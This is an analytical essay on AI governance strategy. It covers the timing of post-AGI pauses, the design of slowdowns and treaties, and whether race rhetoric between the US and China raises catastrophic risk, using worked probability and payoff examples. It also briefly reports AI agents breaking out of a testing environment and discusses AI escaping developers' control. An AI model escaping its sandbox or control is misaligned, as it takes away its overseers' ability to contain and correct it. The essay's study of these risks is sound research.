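Bostrom's more detailed model separates the years before AGI exists from the time between building it and launching it. In one version, AGI is five years away and safety research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year until then. Once researchers can study the real system, the rate rises to 70% a year for about four months, falls to 25% for the following year, and then returns to 5%. On these assumptions, safety research removes about 9.5% of the remaining risk in a month just after AGI is built, more than twenty times the 0.4% or so it removes in a month before then.

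In Bostrom's model, the best pause after building AGI lasts 1.3 years if the risk starts at 50% and 2.2 years if it starts at 80%. If people could also control how quickly AGI arrives, the best choice at a starting risk of 50% would be to build it as soon as possible and then pause for the same 1.3 years. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The best length for these pauses depends on how fast people die during them. If medicine lowered the death rate to the level Bostrom expects after a successful launch, the best pause at a starting risk of 80% would grow from 2.2 to 7.4 years. He doesn't estimate how likely medicine is to do this without superintelligence.

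Gan seems to reach the opposite conclusion in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, where the best time for a one-year pause is usually the very start of the takeoff period because what researchers learn then protects every later step. If the company keeps its usual level of safety research, pausing raises the risk after month 15.9 of 18, because by then the company already has a dangerous model and little development is left for new knowledge to make safer. The best starting date moves to month 9.2 if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of the early knowledge stops being useful. Even then, pausing at month 9.2 instead of at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by only three more points.

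The two models are closer than they seem, because Gan's starts when AI has already automated software engineering. Even an early pause in his model begins with only about eighteen months of full-speed development left, and he doesn't compare it with a pause years earlier. The models differ mainly in how dangerous it is to keep a finished system without launching it. Bostrom assumes that AI can cause a catastrophe only when someone launches it, while Gan assumes that a capable system stays dangerous throughout the pause. Gan's assumption seems more realistic, since OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment in July 2026.

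Slowing down is therefore probably most valuable when AI is advanced enough for researchers to learn about the systems that matter but not yet able to escape their control. A month gained then may be worth many months gained years earlier. Bostrom also warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. But nobody knows exactly when AI will become dangerous, so a government that plans to stop at the last moment may stop too late.

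### Which ways of slowing AI are safest?

Bostrom compares three kinds of pause. In the first, the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions. This pause needs no new enforcement agency and ends when a competitor catches up, so it is unlikely to become permanent. But it can't last much longer than the lead, which he currently puts at a few months. A government moratorium can last longer, but it could push AI work into the military or turn into a permanent ban. An international ban also covers foreign rivals. Strict enforcement could make it permanent or oppressive, while loose enforcement could let AI development continue in secret or in the least cooperative states.

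He also describes a more limited agreement. If the United States and China were level in AI just before it became dangerous, neither could safely pause alone, but both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle. This would keep the careful country from falling behind, and the pause would be less likely to become permanent. The agreement would still need to limit new chips or require a slow restart to prevent a burst of progress afterwards.

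A slowdown should also target the part of the technology that causes the risk, as *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* argues. For example, if the danger comes from AI improving itself, governments could limit the computing power that companies use for AI research and leave ordinary products alone. Customers would then lose less, and companies would have less reason to evade the limit.

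On the evidence here, the safest kind of slowdown is a joint pause that has a fixed end and begins when AI can do much of its own research. It would limit chips as well as training, but let safety research continue. The riskiest is an open-ended ban that one country imposes years too early, with an exemption for its military and no limit on chips. Inspection tools and chip records carry less risk than either, because governments can prepare them now without delaying AI.

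## Does preparing for the hard scenario make it more likely?

In the earlier tables, the safety engineers made the hard scenario less dangerous without changing its probability. Real preparation may change both. A company with better safety techniques might feel free to go faster, and an expert who tells officials to get ready for a race might persuade them to start one. Leverage weighting doesn't count these side effects, just as it doesn't count the benefits of diplomacy.

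### How much extra probability cancels the gain?

In the invented example, preparation that cuts the hard scenario's risk from 50% to 45% lowers the total risk from 26% to 24%. If the same work also raises the hard scenario's probability from 40% to p, and the easier scenario's risk stays at 10%, the total is back at 26% when:

p × 0.45 + (1 − p) × 0.10 = 0.26

This gives p ≈ 0.457, so a rise in the probability of the hard scenario from 40% to about 46% cancels the entire reduction in risk from preparing. In the three-part identity, the shift adds 2.3 percentage points of risk and the interaction subtracts 0.3, because the extra hard futures are slightly safer than they would have been without preparation.

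| Hard scenario's risk falls from 50% to | Saving if its probability stays at 40% | Probability at which the saving disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 2 points | 46% |
| 40% | 4 points | 53% |
| 30% | 8 points | 80% |
| 25% | 10 points | None |

The last reduction in risk can't disappear, even if preparing makes the hard scenario certain, because a 25% risk in that scenario is lower than the overall risk across all scenarios was at the start. An increase in the hard scenario's probability could much more easily cancel the benefit of modest preparation.

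### Telling governments that they are in a race

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) was an early statement of this worry. It distinguished the risks of an actual race from the risks of describing AI development as one, and discussed dangers such as cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) argued that the race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes precautions less likely.

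The talk can matter because each country's best choice may depend on what it expects the other to do, as in Grace's game. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). In their illustrative payoffs, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability c, its expected payoff is 10c from holding back and 1 + c from racing. It should therefore hold back unless it thinks the rival is at least 89% likely to race.

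*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses payoffs of 5 for joint restraint, 3 for racing alone, 1 for a joint race and 0 for being left behind. With these payoffs, the threshold for racing is only a 67% chance that the other side will race. A US official who puts the chance of a Chinese race at 60% should then hold back, but should race if a briefing raises the estimate to 70%. Chinese officials watching the United States can make the same calculation, so a mistaken forecast on one side could come true, which the paper calls a self-fulfilling prophecy. All these payoffs are invented, and nobody knows how close real officials are to any threshold.

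Some preparations could also suggest that a race is under way, even if nobody says so. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum infer that there was no race to AGI in 2025 partly because researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and many leading models were free to download. A government that locked down its laboratories in case of a race would remove these signs of restraint, even if it only wanted to prevent theft.

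The most disputed example is *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He expected superintelligence to give whoever has it an overwhelming military advantage, and urged the United States to compete hard to stay ahead of China. His case was partly about safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his view that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He argued that the leader could use part of its lead to work on alignment, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

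If China will race whatever anyone does, this is a reasonable plan, because making the race less dangerous is a gain. But if a race is only 40% likely, as in the example, a government that follows the advice makes it certain. The lead would then have to cut the hard scenario's risk from 50% to below 26% to reduce the total risk. Cutting it to 40% would lower the total risk by four points if the race stayed 40% likely, but would raise it by 14 points if the race became certain.

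Katzke and Futerman accept Aschenbrenner's premise about military advantage but argue that it makes racing more dangerous. If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power, China would have a strong reason to attack the American project before it was finished. An advantage that large would probably require AI to improve extremely fast, which is when developers are most likely to lose control of it. Whoever controlled the system would also hold enormous power at home. Rendall and colleagues add that the plan needs a US government that cares enough about alignment to give up some of its lead, and they see little sign of such concern in the Trump administration.

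### Safety progress as a licence to speed up

An example from Katzke and Futerman shows how better safety techniques could change a government's decision. In it, the US government decides to build a superintelligence because it sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds one and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It considers a Chinese superintelligence equally bad whether or not China keeps control.

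Suppose instead that the estimated chance of losing control starts at 25%, so the government holds back. If half of all Chinese attempts end in a loss of control, the overall chance of one is 10%. Safety researchers then lower the American risk from 25% to 15%, and the government decides to build. The overall chance of a loss of control rises from 10% to 15%, although the research was sound and everyone estimated the risks correctly.

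Overconfidence would make this worse. Rendall and colleagues fear that apparent success in aligning AGI would make companies and governments complacent. They compare this to nuclear weapons, where decades without a nuclear war have led states to behave as if deterrence will never fail. This analogy is not evidence of how often a safety result has led an AI company to move faster.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to explain what safety research needs in order to work. In this model, development is safe as long as a developer's most capable system is below the capability level the developer can handle safely. Safety research raises that level, but if the developer responds by raising capability just as much, the margin doesn't widen. Speed is also a problem in itself, because if development goes twice as fast, each generation of AI is available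 for only half as long to help with safety research before the next one replaces it.

### Founding a careful developer

People who worry about careless developers sometimes start a more careful one. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, researchers alarmed by the pace at OpenAI left to found Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later described a strategy in which allied democracies would develop AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to chips.

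Two developers that each have a 10% chance of causing a disaster create the 19% risk calculated earlier. Adding a careful third developer with a 5% chance raises the total to 23%. If the newcomer replaces one of the others, the total falls to 14.5%. If all three keep developing AI, the newcomer lowers the total only if its example or lobbying brings the other two below about 7.7% each. These figures leave out any pressure that a third competitor puts on the others to hurry.

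A company at the frontier also has influence that an outside critic lacks. When AI workers asked in July 2026 for the means to slow development, Anthropic's support counted for more because it was one of the companies that would have to slow down. Whether that influence makes up for years of extra competition depends on how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved without Anthropic, and nobody can observe that.

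### Preparation that makes a race less likely

The government in Katzke and Futerman's example decides to build because it thinks it has only a 10% chance of losing control. If safety tests showed that the chance was really 25%, it would hold back. So research that uncovers danger can make the hard scenario less likely, even when the researchers only meant to make a race safer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a warning is little use to a developer who cannot stop, and much safety research consists of finding out whether systems are dangerous. But clear warnings may also convince governments to create a way to stop.

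Preparation can also make agreements easier to check. Katzke and Futerman expect that a superintelligence project would need data centres too large to hide from satellites, and they suggest adding whistleblowers, independent auditors and controls built into chips. In their trust dilemma, imperfect inspections are enough if they convince each country that the other is more than 11% likely to be holding back. That threshold depends on the payoffs, and would be 50% if the payoff for racing alone were 9 instead of 2.

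Inspections can fail by revealing too much as well as too little. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because monitoring close enough to catch cheating often exposes other military secrets. A treaty on AI in general would have this problem, since armies and ordinary businesses use much the same systems. A treaty limited to superintelligence projects might avoid it if countries kept those projects and their military AI in separate data centres. The monitoring tools won't work forever, because better algorithms could eventually let a project fit into a smaller, less visible data centre.

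People who learn about AI risk while preparing for a race may later support restraint. They may also use their knowledge in other ways, as Aschenbrenner did when he started an investment fund. Transformer says the fund now manages over $1.5 billion, mostly invested in energy, chips and data centres. Nobody seems to have counted how many people do each.

Even a small effect in this direction is useful. If preparation that cuts the hard scenario's risk to 45% also lowers its probability from 40% to 38%, the total reduction in risk grows from 2 to 2.7 percentage points.

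### Has race talk changed decisions?

US export controls are the best evidence that forecasts of powerful AI have influenced governments. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. According to Transformer, it did so partly because officials feared that the first country to reach AGI would gain permanent dominance. Transformer, citing *WIRED*, attributes much of the work to a few people who had overlapped at a Washington research centre and the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had earlier studied existential risk at Oxford.

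The account shows that people who had thought about catastrophic AI were involved in the chip controls, but the government had other reasons to deny chips to a military rival. It is also unclear whether the controls made a race more likely. They slowed a competitor, but they may have helped persuade China that it needed an independent chip industry.

Politicians and companies use the AI race with China as an argument against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls the result a "Regulation Sacrifice" and quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said the United States would beat China through innovation, not European-style rules. Lawfare reports similar arguments from lobbyists who wanted a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that a safety-testing bill would let China take the lead. These cases show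 what lobbyists expected to be persuasive, but not whether any legislator voted differently as a result.

Officials sometimes cited the AI race with China only after making a decision. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, the same day that the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. His AI adviser David Sacks then said that R1 had shown Trump was right to revoke it. Officials have also used the race to support opposite policies. The Biden administration cited it as a reason to keep chips from China, and the Trump administration cited it as a reason to sell American technology as widely as possible, so the race probably doesn't explain either policy very well.

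Warnings about an AI race can also fail to persuade people. Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. According to Transformer, one official concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, a few months after Aschenbrenner's essay appeared, a US commission on China recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI. But Katzke and Futerman wrote that December that the idea had not yet significantly influenced military or industrial policy.

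Evidence from the Chinese side is even thinner. The policy analyst Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the US government published a plan that opened by declaring a race for "global dominance" in AI. A Chinese participant there said the plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. This is a single second-hand remark, but it describes the effect that critics of race talk fear.

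*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment that paired participants in a game of at least five rounds. In each round, a player moved forward one step by choosing safe development or one and a half steps by choosing unsafe development, which paid more but added to the player's own risk of a setback. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people. In its fullest versions, the odds that a player chose unsafe development were 80–90% higher when the opponent had just chosen it. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though less consistently.

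Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful and that people's attitudes to risk would explain their choices. The data supported neither prediction, and they found the response to the opponent afterwards, in exploratory analyses. The players reacted to what a rival had done, not to claims about what a rival might do, and the setback hurt only the player who took the risk. The experiment therefore makes it more plausible that people copy a reckless competitor, but it doesn't test the effect of talking about a race.

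Much of the criticism comes from a small group of writers. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the 2018 paper and the research behind the Transformer article, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote two of the papers discussed here. Transformer discloses that its main funder supported some of the organisations in the article.

### Was the race coming anyway?

People who prepare for a race can answer that they didn't start it. China announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged in their paper that race rhetoric reflected real changes in strategy. Companies were already competing for scarce researchers. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the US Senate that restricting American firms would let Chinese ones get ahead, and military contractors had their own reasons to say similar things. If everyone who studied AI risk had kept quiet, executives and contractors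 would still have made these arguments, and governments would have had less advice about safety.

The reply changes the arithmetic a lot. If race talk raises the hard scenario's probability by 5.7 percentage points, but people who prepare for a race cause only a tenth of that increase, they add about 0.2 points to total risk. Preparation that cuts the hard scenario's risk to 45% would still lower total risk by about 1.8 points.

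However, the reply is stronger for companies than for governments. American companies have clearly been competing to build more capable AI, but it is much less clear that China's government has joined a race to superintelligence. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want a powerful general-purpose technology, not AGI. Transformer adds that Beijing has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state project would need. China's latest five-year plan does mention exploring routes to general AI, and Rendall and colleagues say only that China doesn't appear to be racing in public. If Beijing hasn't decided whether to race, what American experts and officials say could still affect its decision.

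People can also avoid race talk without staying silent. A researcher can publish a way to detect deception in AI systems without mentioning China. Someone who has to brief officials about a possible race can explain how it would endanger the winner as well as the loser. Katzke and Futerman use this argument to get from the assumption that superintelligence would be a decisive weapon to the conclusion that both countries should agree not to build it.
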